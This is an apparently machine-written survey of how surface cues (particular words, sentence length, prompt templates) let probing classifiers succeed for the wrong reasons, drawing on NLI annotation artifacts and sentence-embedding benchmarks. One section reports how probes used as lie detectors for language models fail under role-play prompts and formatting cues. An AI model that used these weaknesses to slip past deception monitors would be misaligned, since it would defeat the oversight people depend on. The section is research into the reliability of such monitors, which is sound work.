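# Word, length and template cues as shortcuts in probing datasets

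## How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out whether they contain information about a property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, the truth of a sentence, or the harmfulness of a request. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to about 2015, when researchers used it to look for grammar and meaning in word vectors. AI safety researchers have since adopted probes as possible lie detectors for language models.

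The usual evidence that a probe works is a high score on held-out examples. But the labels in a dataset often correlate with a much simpler feature than the property the probe is meant to detect, such as a particular word, the length of the text or a fixed phrase in the prompt. A probe that detects the simpler feature instead can get the same score.

### Training and scoring a probe

When a language model processes a text, it computes at every layer a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Such a list is an activation, written h. To build a probe, a researcher freezes the network, so that nothing in it changes any more, runs a set of labelled texts through it and stores the activations. The probe itself is usually linear. It has one weight for each number in h, plus a constant b, and it computes

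score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe predicts that the property is present if the score is positive and absent if it is negative. Training converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log of their probability. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached such classifiers to every layer of image networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without altering what they measure.

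An activation often has more dimensions than the dataset has examples, so a linear probe can fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels mean. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. All 148 classified every training image correctly, but their accuracy on new images averaged 81%. Researchers therefore report scores on a held-out test set, which is data not used in training.

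Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the line between "present" and "absent" falls. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Values well below 0.5 are also informative, because they mean the probe systematically ranks negative examples above positive ones.

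### Two rules that fit the same data

The intended property, z, is the one the researcher cares about. A surface cue, s, is any feature that someone could read off the text without understanding it. The researcher sets the label, y, according to z, but s may agree with z on every example in the dataset.

Because z = s on every example in the dataset, a probe that always answers z and a probe that always answers s give identical answers on any test split. Any statistic computed from answers and labels is therefore the same for both. A larger test set drawn from the same data or a new random split would not change this. Only an example on which z and s differ could distinguish the two probes.

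The remedy is to make such examples. Let the intended property be past tense and the cue be the word "yesterday":

| | contains "yesterday" | lacks "yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| **past tense** | She walked home yesterday. (train) | She walked home. (test) |
| **present tense** | She remembers yesterday. (test) | She walks home. (train) |

Both rules fit the training cells perfectly. On the test cells, a probe that detects tense gets everything right (AUROC 1), while one that detects the word gets everything wrong (AUROC 0).

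Suppose the property z (here tense) and the shortcut s (here the word) are each coded as +1 or −1, and the activations carry both, so that the probe's score is a·z + c·s. In the training cells s = z and the score is (a + c)·z, so training fixes the sum a + c but not how it is split between a and c. In the test cells s = −z and the score is (a − c)·z, so the probe is right only if a is larger than c. In practice, the split depends mostly on how strongly the network encodes each feature. If tense and word lie along perpendicular directions, the standard penalty on large weights divides the total in proportion to the square of each signal's size. A word signal twice as large as the tense signal then contributes four fifths of the total, and the probe fails every test sentence even though the activations carry tense. Failure on the test cells is therefore evidence against the probe, but it does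 not show that the network lacks the property.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran this design on 20 tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also has "the" before "a"; in the test sentences, the two features conflict. A correlation of +1 between predictions and labels means that the model followed the linguistic rule throughout, and −1 means that it followed the surface rule. The study retrained whole versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on each task rather than training a probe on frozen activations, so its results apply to probes only by analogy. Models shown to represent the linguistic features still often adopted the surface rule. A few conflicting training examples could change which rule a model adopted; for the most heavily pretrained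 model, on one pair of features, 10 such sentences in a training set of 10,000 were enough.

Lie detectors for language models are a recent example. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The system prompt (the instructions at the top of the conversation) therefore predicted perfectly whether an answer was true. On these data, most existing probes reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then put the true and false answers under the same role-play prompt. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328.

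Another probe, trained on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts, had almost the same score as before (0.901, down from 0.906). But it scored only 0.032 on a further test in which the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it, for example by using the square brackets that the prompt asked for. This score means that the probe ranked the false answer above the true one almost every time. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.5 on this test.

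These results do not establish a single cause for the failures under role-play. Having a flat-earther persona give the true answer removes the clue in the system prompt, but it also makes the true answer unlikely and contrary to the instructions. On Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the separate tests for likelihood, persona belief and obedience almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 with both answers under the role-play prompt. The probe was therefore affected by some further cue that von Klinski and colleagues had not identified.

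### Present, sufficient, used

Arguments about shortcuts tend to conflate three claims: that the data contain a cue, that the cue alone is enough to produce the score, and that the probe uses the cue. Each claim needs its own evidence, since establishing one does not establish the next.

Counting is enough to show that a dataset contains a cue. If "yesterday" appears in 80% of the past-tense sentences and 5% of the others, it is a cue to tense, whether or not any network uses it.

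To show that surface cues are enough to solve the task, researchers need a text-only baseline, which is a classifier given only those cues. If word counts alone reach 90% and the probe reaches 91%, the probe's score is little evidence that it found the intended property, though it may have. If the probe beats the baseline by a wide margin, something beyond those cues must be contributing, but it could be another cue that nobody thought to include. Belinkov describes related comparisons, including majority-class and random-network baselines in sentence-embedding suites, and control tasks, whose random labels a probe can get right only by memorizing.

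Showing that the probe uses the cue requires separating the cue from the property and checking the predictions, as in the test cells of the table above. Editing the input can also separate them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label.

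Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether cues are sufficient for a probe to succeed, without naming the cues in advance. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that the probe marked as horses. Then they trained a second probe with those mistakes as its positive examples. Across concepts, these second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concepts, even though none of their positive examples contained the concept. Ordinary probes averaged 81%, and guessing would give 50%. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.44 for the vectors of two different but related concepts, sink and toilet. This similarity suggests that ordinary probes also use the cues, though it is less direct evidence than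 a test in which cue and concept conflict.

A suspiciously high score on some inputs can reveal that a probe is using a shortcut. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) studies models that read diagrams. Its probes had to report the color of the node labelled A from the activations for small patches of the image. The paper reports 100% accuracy on patches that contained colored nodes, because the probe gave the color of the patch whether or not the node was A. To fix this, the study added diagrams without any node A, for which the correct answer was "not applicable".

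A probe can also accurately detect a property that the network does not need, so its success does not show that the network uses that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on a task in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the resulting vectors with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The training and test sets shared no key words, so memorized words cannot explain the result.

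### The inference datasets of 2018

Much of the current concern about cues in language data goes back to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The best-known dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), appeared in 2015 with about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each label.

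In 2018 two groups working in parallel tested classifiers that saw only the hypotheses, not the premises. The task should have been unsolvable this way, since the label describes a relation between the two sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a neural classifier on ten datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat guessing the most common label on six of the ten. On one, a dataset about the roles that nouns play in events,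 it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system with access to both sentences.

Some individual words in SNLI strongly predict the label. Poliak and colleagues found that "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Contradictions also accounted for 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and 84% of the 49 occurrences of "cat". "Tall" and "because" were associated with neutral, and "instrument" with entailment. Length was also informative. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

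Workers could produce these patterns while writing carefully and in good faith. A worker who has to contradict a caption about people doing things can write that they are asleep, or that nobody is there. Many of the photos showed dogs, which probably explains why "cat" appears so often in contradictions. An easy way to write a neutral sentence is to add a reason or purpose that the caption does not mention, which makes the sentence longer. An easy way to write an entailed one is to drop details or replace "dog" with "animal". The instructions encouraged the same choices. Their example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" in the neutral one. Gururangan and colleagues called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts, a term that now covers any surface cue that predicts the labels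 because of how people wrote, sampled or labelled a dataset.

The cues alone were enough for a good part of the score. To test whether full systems also used them, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The strongest of three systems that read both sentences scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. The drop is consistent with that conclusion, but the system was clearly doing something else as well, because one that followed exactly the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier would, by construction, have scored zero on the hard part.

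Removing these cues from a finished dataset is difficult because it can create new ones. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in neutral or entailed sentences, so it becomes a cue that the label is not contradiction. Having language models write the inference data has not removed the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers given only the hypothesis score well on such data, and classifiers trained on one model's sentences do better on another model's sentences than on the human-written ones in SNLI. Different models may well write in similar ways, which matters because researchers now commonly use them to write probing data.

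### A test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned the hunt for give-away words into a standard significance test. Take a word that occurs n times, and let p be the share of those occurrences that fall in a given class. If the word had nothing to do with the label, the expected share p₀ would be 1/2 for two balanced classes, or 1/3 for the three labels of SNLI. The test statistic is

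z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

(This z is the usual name for the statistic and is unrelated to the intended property above.) If a word appears 200 times, and 65% of those appearances are in one of two balanced classes, the denominator is √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035, and z = 0.15/0.035 ≈ 4.2. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 90,000 tries.

Testing every word in a dataset creates many chances for a false positive. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. The word with a z of 4.2 would fall short. In a small probing dataset with 500 distinct words, the threshold is about 4.1, and the same word would count as an artifact. If it occurred 300 times instead of 200, its z would be 5.2, which exceeds both thresholds.

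Because z grows with the square root of n, it measures how sure one can be that a correlation exists more than how large the correlation is. A word with 51% of its 100,000 occurrences in one class has a z above 6 but is nearly useless for guessing the label. Even ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near" were among the strongest deviations in SNLI. Still, when Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI, the predicted probability of a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z for that class than for those with the lowest. They concede that single words are an unnatural input, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

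They also worked out why collecting more data does not help. A writer might think up examples without bias but discard a fraction r of those in which some word appears with the "wrong" label. In the remaining examples, the word appears with the "right" label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 65% when r is about 0.46. More examples from the same writer only bring the observed share closer to 65%, and the z-value keeps rising.

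### When a cue is fair evidence

A word that correlates with a label may be legitimate evidence for it. Most film reviews containing "amazing" are favorable, for example, and that is hardly a defect of the data. Gardner and colleagues take the stricter view that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and judges the sentence as a whole.

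Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different cases alike. In a set of reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with praise, as in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the verdict unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Using a toy grammar whose sentences have only a topic, a verb and an adjective, he shows that all correlations between words and labels vanish only if topic and verdict are independent and exactly half of the sentences of each kind contain a negation. Real datasets will almost never meet such conditions. On his account, a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a harmful shortcut, and someone who knows the subject has to judge which correlations are harmful.

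Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish between spurious features. The first is the chance that the label would change if the word were different, and the second is the chance that adding the word would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a good classifier should ignore it. The word "not" in an inference pair is high on the first and low on the second, because the label can't be determined without it but also depends on other words. A classifier should therefore use "not", and it goes wrong only if it uses nothing else.

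The distinction also complicates the 2×2 test. Changing the label while keeping "not" in place means changing other words, and the new sentences may be hard for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of pairs in which the premise and hypothesis share most of their words but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The model got 93.6% right on pairs taken from MultiNLI and 56.2% on a purpose-built set full of passives and adverbs such as "probably". Testing only on the second set would have made the model look far more dependent on shared words than testing only on the first.

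Whether a probe has succeeded for the wrong reason depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A tense probe that responds to the ending "-ed" is using a surface cue, but that ending is a large part of how English marks past tense. Such a probe can support the claim that the activations carry information about verb endings. To claim that they carry information about when the event happened, the researcher should also test the probe on "she slept", which is past tense without "-ed", and "the painted door opens", which is present tense but contains "-ed".

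## Sentence length and word content in sentence-embedding tests

The tense of the main verb is one of ten properties in a 2018 suite of tests that became a popular benchmark for sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole sentence, which a computer can use, for instance, to search for sentences with similar meanings. The simplest way to make one is to average the vectors of the sentence's words; another is to use an encoder, a neural network that reads the words in order. Researchers train probes on these vectors because nobody can tell by looking at one what information about the sentence it has kept. They first tested for sentence length and word content as properties in their own right, but soon had to control for them as cues in tests for other properties.

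### Length, words and order

In *Fine-grained analysis of sentence embeddings using auxiliary prediction tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017) trained probes on three tasks. For length, the probe received the sentence vector and predicted which of several ranges the word count fell in. For content, it also received the vector of a single word and predicted whether the sentence contained that word. For order, it also received the vectors of two words from the sentence and predicted which came first.

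Averaged word vectors reveal length surprisingly well, considering that averaging divides by the number of words. The reason has to do with the norm, which is the length of a vector if one pictures it as an arrow. Suppose that word vectors scatter independently around a mean μ with total variance v. The average of n of them then has an expected squared norm of

|μ|² + v/n

so longer sentences have shorter arrows. With μ = 0 and v = 1, the typical norm is 1/√n, which is 0.45 for a sentence of five words and 0.19 for one of 28. A linear probe cannot compute a norm, because a norm is not a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, but a probe with a hidden layer can approximate one. In the 2018 suite, a probe with a hidden layer put 66.6% of averaged vectors in the right length range and a linear probe 54.8%, where guessing gets 20.0%. The linear probe may be using punctuation. If every sentence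 ends in one full stop, the full stop's vector makes up exactly 1/n of the average.

A probe on averaged vectors can therefore use length whatever property it is meant to detect.

The probe in the order task received the two word vectors as well as the sentence vector, so it could learn that "the" tends to come early in a sentence and score above chance without using the sentence vector.

### Ten tasks and their controls

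Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, reworked the three tests so that the probe's only input is the sentence vector, and added seven more. The sentences come from a corpus of books and are 5 to 28 words long. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, and a parser (a program that analyses grammar) supplies the grammatical labels. In their conference slides, they called the tasks "horse-free", presumably a reference to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

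In one task, a probe must predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, meaning the number of levels of phrases nested inside one another. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe could pass by estimating length. To prevent this, the researchers sampled sentences so that depth and length no longer correlate. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because its phrases sit side by side.

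For tense, the probe must say whether the main verb is in the present or the past. If "walked" were the main verb of some sentences in training and of others in the test, the probe could simply memorize that "walked" means past. So no target verb form occurs in both sets. The same rule covers the nouns in two further tasks, which ask whether the subject and the direct object of the main clause are singular or plural. It is a lexical split, though only for the target words. The rest of the sentence may contain any verbs and nouns. (Researchers who probe single words have another guard against memorization, random labels fixed for each word, which the next section takes up.)

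The odd-word task replaces one noun or verb in an ordinary sentence with another, changing "real or a ploy" to "real or a spoonful", for example. The probe must classify sentences as changed or unchanged. A random replacement would often create a pair of neighbouring words that is very rare in English, so a table of word pairs would be enough to detect the change. The researchers therefore chose replacements that form pairs about as frequent as the original ones. They also used each replacement in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

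In the clause-order task, half of the sentences have their two clauses reversed. For example, "It was late, but she kept reading" would become "She kept reading, but it was late." If writers tend to put the shorter clause first, a long opening clause would be a sign of reversal, so the researchers balanced the sentences for clause length.

### What the baselines reach

Conneau and colleagues published these tasks with several baselines, so readers can check how well the controls worked. Two of the baselines are text-only. One uses only the number of words in the sentence, and the other is a simple classifier on word counts, weighted so that words found in most sentences matter less (TF-IDF). A third baseline averages pretrained word vectors, which adds information about each word but still ignores word order.

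The main encoder, BiLSTM-max, reads the sentence in both directions and computes a vector at each word. For each dimension, it then keeps the largest value across all words. The table gives its scores after training to translate English into French and with random, untrained weights. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Length alone | Word counts | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder |
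|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Swapped neighbours | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
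| Object number | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Odd word | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Clause order | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Controlling for sentence length in the tree-depth test removed length as a useful cue but left other surface cues in place. Length alone scores 18.1%, practically the same as guessing, while averaged word vectors reach 37.1%, more than half of the way from guessing to the translation encoder's score. These averages contain no word order, so they cannot represent a tree. Conneau and colleagues suspect that they pick up parts of speech, which hint at the structure. For example, a sentence that opens with a question word will often also contain an auxiliary verb.

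The Tense task does not control for sentence length, but length alone gets only 56.5%, compared with 77.7% for word counts and 89.1% for averaged word vectors. The translation encoder gets 89.5%, just 0.4 points more than the averaged vectors, which ignore word order. Its score therefore does not show that it has learned to find the main verb.

Conneau and colleagues report "a healthy gap" between the best baselines and the human upper bound, except on the tasks that directly test length or word content. Tense is another exception, since averaged vectors exceed its bound of 85.0%. That bound is an estimate of how often the parser labelled tense correctly, based on one author's check of 200 sentences. Its margin of error is about five points either way, which could explain the tense result. But it cannot explain the scores of an encoder trained to reproduce the same parser's trees, which got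 95.1% on subject number against a bound of 88.0%. Conneau and colleagues conclude that this encoder had learned the parser's mistakes.

Across more than 40 kinds of sentence embedding, higher scores on the word-content test correlated with better results on every practical task tested, such as judging sentiment or detecting paraphrases, while higher scores on the length test correlated with worse results on most of them. Encoders that do well on practical tasks may owe much of their success to preserving information about which words a sentence contains.

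### Redundancy or confound

Conneau and colleagues suggest that word counts predict tense well because verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, so the other verbs indicate the answer even when the probe has not seen the main verb in training. The word-count classifier's strongest cues for past tense were verbs such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced". In 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb has the majority tense of the sentence. The corresponding figures for subject and object number are 75.9% and 78.7%. The researchers regard this as redundancy expected in natural language, not as a confound in the data.

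This reply has considerable merit. The pattern differs from the annotation artifacts in inference data, where "Nobody" signalled a contradiction because of how people did a writing task. Novelists keep their tenses consistent for reasons unrelated to the test, so another collection of novels would probably show the same regularity. A past-tense verb elsewhere in the sentence is also evidence that the sentence is about the past. If the claim is only that a vector carries information about tense, an averaged vector passes the test fairly.

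But Conneau and colleagues make the stronger claim that an encoder needs more than tense and number to solve these three tasks, because it must also identify the main clause and its subject or object. A probe that always answers with the majority tense would score 95.2% without identifying the main clause, while one that always finds the main verb would score 100%. The task can therefore separate the two probes by at most 4.8 points, and errors in the parser's labels obscure even that difference. This redundancy confounds the claim about structure.

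The test set already contains sentences that could settle the matter. In about 480 of its 10,000 sentences, the main verb goes against the majority, as in the conflicting cells of the "yesterday" example. An encoder could get all of these wrong and still score 95%, so a single accuracy for the whole set doesn't show how well it handles them.

On the subject-number task, always guessing the majority number would score 75.9%. The translation encoder scores 90.3%, so it must be using something else. Part of the difference could come from single words that agree with the subject, such as "is" and "were", because averaged vectors also beat the majority rule, with 82.1%. The encoder still beats the average by about eight points on subject number and nine on object number. These margins are much better evidence of sensitivity to structure than any of the tense results, although some of the advantage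 exists before training.

### An encoder that has learned nothing

An untrained encoder has random weights, so it has not learned grammar or meaning. Conneau and colleagues gave untrained encoders the same pretrained word vectors as trained ones. Comparing the two shows how much training adds to a score, which a text-only baseline cannot show. For BiLSTM-max, training on translation adds 0.3 points on tense, 4.5 on subject number, 5.5 on tree depth and 7.2 on object number, but lowers the word content score by 30.5 points.

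A network with random weights can preserve word order without training. At each step, it multiplies its previous state by a fixed random matrix and adds the contribution of the next word. The first word of a sentence therefore goes through more multiplications than the last, so a word's effect on the final vector depends on its position. This helps explain why the untrained encoder detects swapped neighbouring words 70.6% of the time, while averaged vectors stay at 50.8%.

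The odd-word result is harder to explain, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence and position should not help. The untrained encoder scores 73.3%, the translation encoder 73.2% and averaged vectors 54.2%. Conneau and colleagues compared the untrained encoder with human judges on the same sentences. People accepted 62% of the sentences as intact, when 48% were. The encoder marked 83% as changed. Its accuracy on these sentences was therefore at most 69%, which it would reach only if it caught all of the 52% that had been changed and was right about the 17% it called intact. The researchers found no pattern in its errors.

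The other encoders' scores suggest a shared cue. Nearly all BiLSTM-max encoders score between 73.2% and 73.6%, whether they learned to translate, copy their input, parse or predict the next sentence. Several convolutional encoders fall in the same narrow range despite their very different design. Both designs end by taking the maximum of each dimension over the sentence. A BiLSTM that outputs its last state never scored above 55.6%, however it was trained. Taking the maximum may therefore expose some trace of the replacement procedure. A baseline that takes the maximum of the raw word vectors would help check this. The published baselines include averages, and Conneau and colleagues mention that sums give similar results, but none of the baselines takes the maximum.

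Word counts also score oddly on this task, since 38.0% on 10,000 sentences is much too far below 50% to be chance, and reversing every answer would give 62.0%. Conneau and colleagues nevertheless take the below-chance scores as confirmation that word pairs do not reveal the replaced word. A likely cause of the low scores is the control that prevents any replacement word from recurring across the sets. A classifier learns to associate the replacements in training with "changed", but those words can appear in the test set only where a sentence's original writer put them. If this is the cause, the control created a new cue, as can happen when inference data is repaired.

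These results mean that the trained encoders' 73% is not evidence that training made them sensitive to odd words, though they don't prove that the encoders are insensitive to them.

### What the word vectors bring along

Even the untrained encoders in these tests start from word vectors pretrained on a large body of text. To measure how much these vectors contribute, Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on natural language inference, starting from either pretrained or random word vectors, and probed both kinds for tense, subject number and object number. For the simplest encoder, which adds up the word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% without the pretrained vectors, a loss of 70% of its margin over guessing. Subject number fell from 76.9% to 67.0% and object number from 75.4% to 64.7%. Accuracy also fell on all three properties for the encoders that read the words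 in order.

These losses help explain why averaged vectors still predict tense under the lexical split. Pretraining gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, as past-tense verbs do. A probe trained on sentences with "walked" can therefore classify "announced" as past tense without having seen it in training. The split prevents the probe from memorizing verbs, but the probe can still use tense information that each verb's vector contains before the encoder processes the sentence.

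Ravichander and colleagues also showed that encoders retain word content that their task does not require. In their toy task, a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. This did not affect the answer, but probes could still identify which strings contained a c from the network's vectors, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a network keeps it mainly when it has spare capacity.

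### Topic as a cue

The words of a sentence also reveal its topic, which can correlate with a label. Sentences about history, for example, would tend to be in the past tense. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, test whether probes rely on topic. They sort a dataset into topics according to which words occur together, train a probe on sentences from one topic, and test it on held-out sentences from the same topic and from all the others. If the probe relies on topic, its score should drop on the other topics. They repeat this with 5 to 50 topics and average the results. To encode each sentence, they average its token vectors from BERT or RoBERTa, two language models. They compare these encodings with averaged GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur together.

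The task with swapped neighbours served as a check, because swapping two words cannot change the topic, and its scores hardly changed. On tense, the AUROC for GloVe fell from 0.928 on familiar topics to 0.867 on new ones. For the best layer of BERT it fell from 0.950 to 0.915, so BERT kept more than nine tenths of its margin over guessing. Topic matters more for idioms, where the probe classifies a phrase such as "blow the whistle" as figurative or literal. BERT's best layer fell from 0.861 to 0.771, losing a quarter of its margin, and GloVe lost over 40% of its own.

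Some of these losses may have little to do with topic. New topics bring new vocabulary, and Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher note that sentences with the same idiom tend to fall into the same topic, so an unfamiliar topic often means an unfamiliar idiom. For tense, the original split kept verbs from occurring in both the training and test data. Their procedure splits the sentences again within each topic and does not appear to keep the verbs in the training data out of the familiar-topic test. Memorized verbs could therefore account for part of the drop.

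They also conclude that BERT and RoBERTa rely primarily on topic, but the data don't support so strong a claim. One argument is that the two models score higher on tasks where GloVe depends more on topic. The correlations are only 0.28 and 0.33 over about ten tasks, too few for a correlation below 0.63 to pass the usual test of significance. The argument also holds only if GloVe vectors contain little besides topic. Yet averaged GloVe vectors do well on tense and number, most likely because the vector of a verb or noun encodes its tense or number. The test is still useful because it measures the effect of changing one particular cue.

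### Ambiguity, complexity and templates

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, tested whether a multilingual version of BERT encodes ambiguity, using 461 image captions with an ambiguous verb and 461 random captions from the same source. The probes scored above 50% throughout, but a classifier that used only word counts did about as well. In one comparison, the probe scored 58% and the word-count classifier 66%. The words "man" and "woman" were among the strongest signs that a caption was not ambiguous. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the model does not encode ambiguity in an accessible way. A more cautious reading is that this dataset can't be used to determine whether it does.

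Complexity looked more promising. The sentences had human ratings of how complex they were, and the probe clearly beat the word counts. However, the complex English sentences average 24.8 words and the simple ones 14.0, and Bhattacharya and colleagues concede that length alone could account for the result. Their baseline is poorly suited to rule this out. Software for TF-IDF usually rescales each text's vector to the same norm, which hides most of the information about length. A classifier that sees only the number of words would have been a better comparison. (Length causes similar trouble for detectors of false answers from language models, the subject of a later section.)

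Their strongest warning is about templates. They tested grammaticality with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. The pairs were generated by filling slots in fixed frames. BLiMP was meant for comparing the probabilities a language model gives to the two sentences in a pair, but a classifier trained on the sentences can learn the frames. One set contrasts "There was a rug disappearing" with "There was every rug disappearing", and the word "every" after "There was" is enough to identify the bad sentence. Word counts predicted acceptability almost perfectly on most of the sets about meaning and accurately on 19 of the 26 about syntax.

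A dataset built from templates can avoid the word-content shortcut if every word appears equally often under both labels. In the agreement sets, for example, "this sketch" is correct and "this sketches" is not, but "this", "these", "sketch" and "sketches" each occur equally often in correct and incorrect sentences, so only the combination of words distinguishes the two. On the seven syntactic sets where word counts failed to predict the label, BERT's accuracy rose steeply after its second or third layer, as one would expect if the network computes something there that the separate words do not provide.

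### Sentence encoders since BERT

The encoders that people use for search today are mostly transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but many of them still end by averaging token vectors. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, examined three: E5, MPNet and MiniLM. They approximate each token's vector as a weighted sum of a small number of learned directions, some of which turn out to match a grammatical category, such as numerals or adjectives. Since averaging is linear, the weight of a direction in the sentence vector is simply its average weight over the tokens:

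z̄ₖ = (z₁ₖ + z₂ₖ + … + z_Tₖ) / T

Here zₜₖ is the weight of direction k in token t, and T is the number of tokens. In a ten-token sentence, a direction with weight 1 in every token has z̄ₖ = 1, and so does a direction with weight 10 in one token and 0 in the rest. The average therefore does not separate a faint property of the whole sentence from a strong property of one word. It also depends on sentence length as well as content, because a word's weight is divided by five in a five-token sentence and by twenty in a twenty-token sentence. A transformer adjusts each token's vector to its context, so the average can contain some information about order and structure, unlike the averaged word vectors of 2018.

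Tehenan and colleagues also probed individual tokens. A linear probe on MiniLM identified parts of speech with 89% accuracy and a nonlinear one with 94%. They compared these figures only with shuffled inputs and random predictions, which both scored near chance. Neither baseline shows how accurately part of speech could be predicted from the word alone, and most English words have one usual part of speech.

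Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared three ways of representing a sentence in four models of the BERT family: averaging the token vectors, using the vector of the special token that BERT places at the start of the text to represent the whole, and using the vector of a token picked at random. On a benchmark of 216 tasks, averaging most often scored best for morphology, syntax and meaning, and the special token was usually close behind. The benchmark includes tasks from BLiMP, so some of the high scores may come from the give-away words that Bhattacharya and colleagues found.

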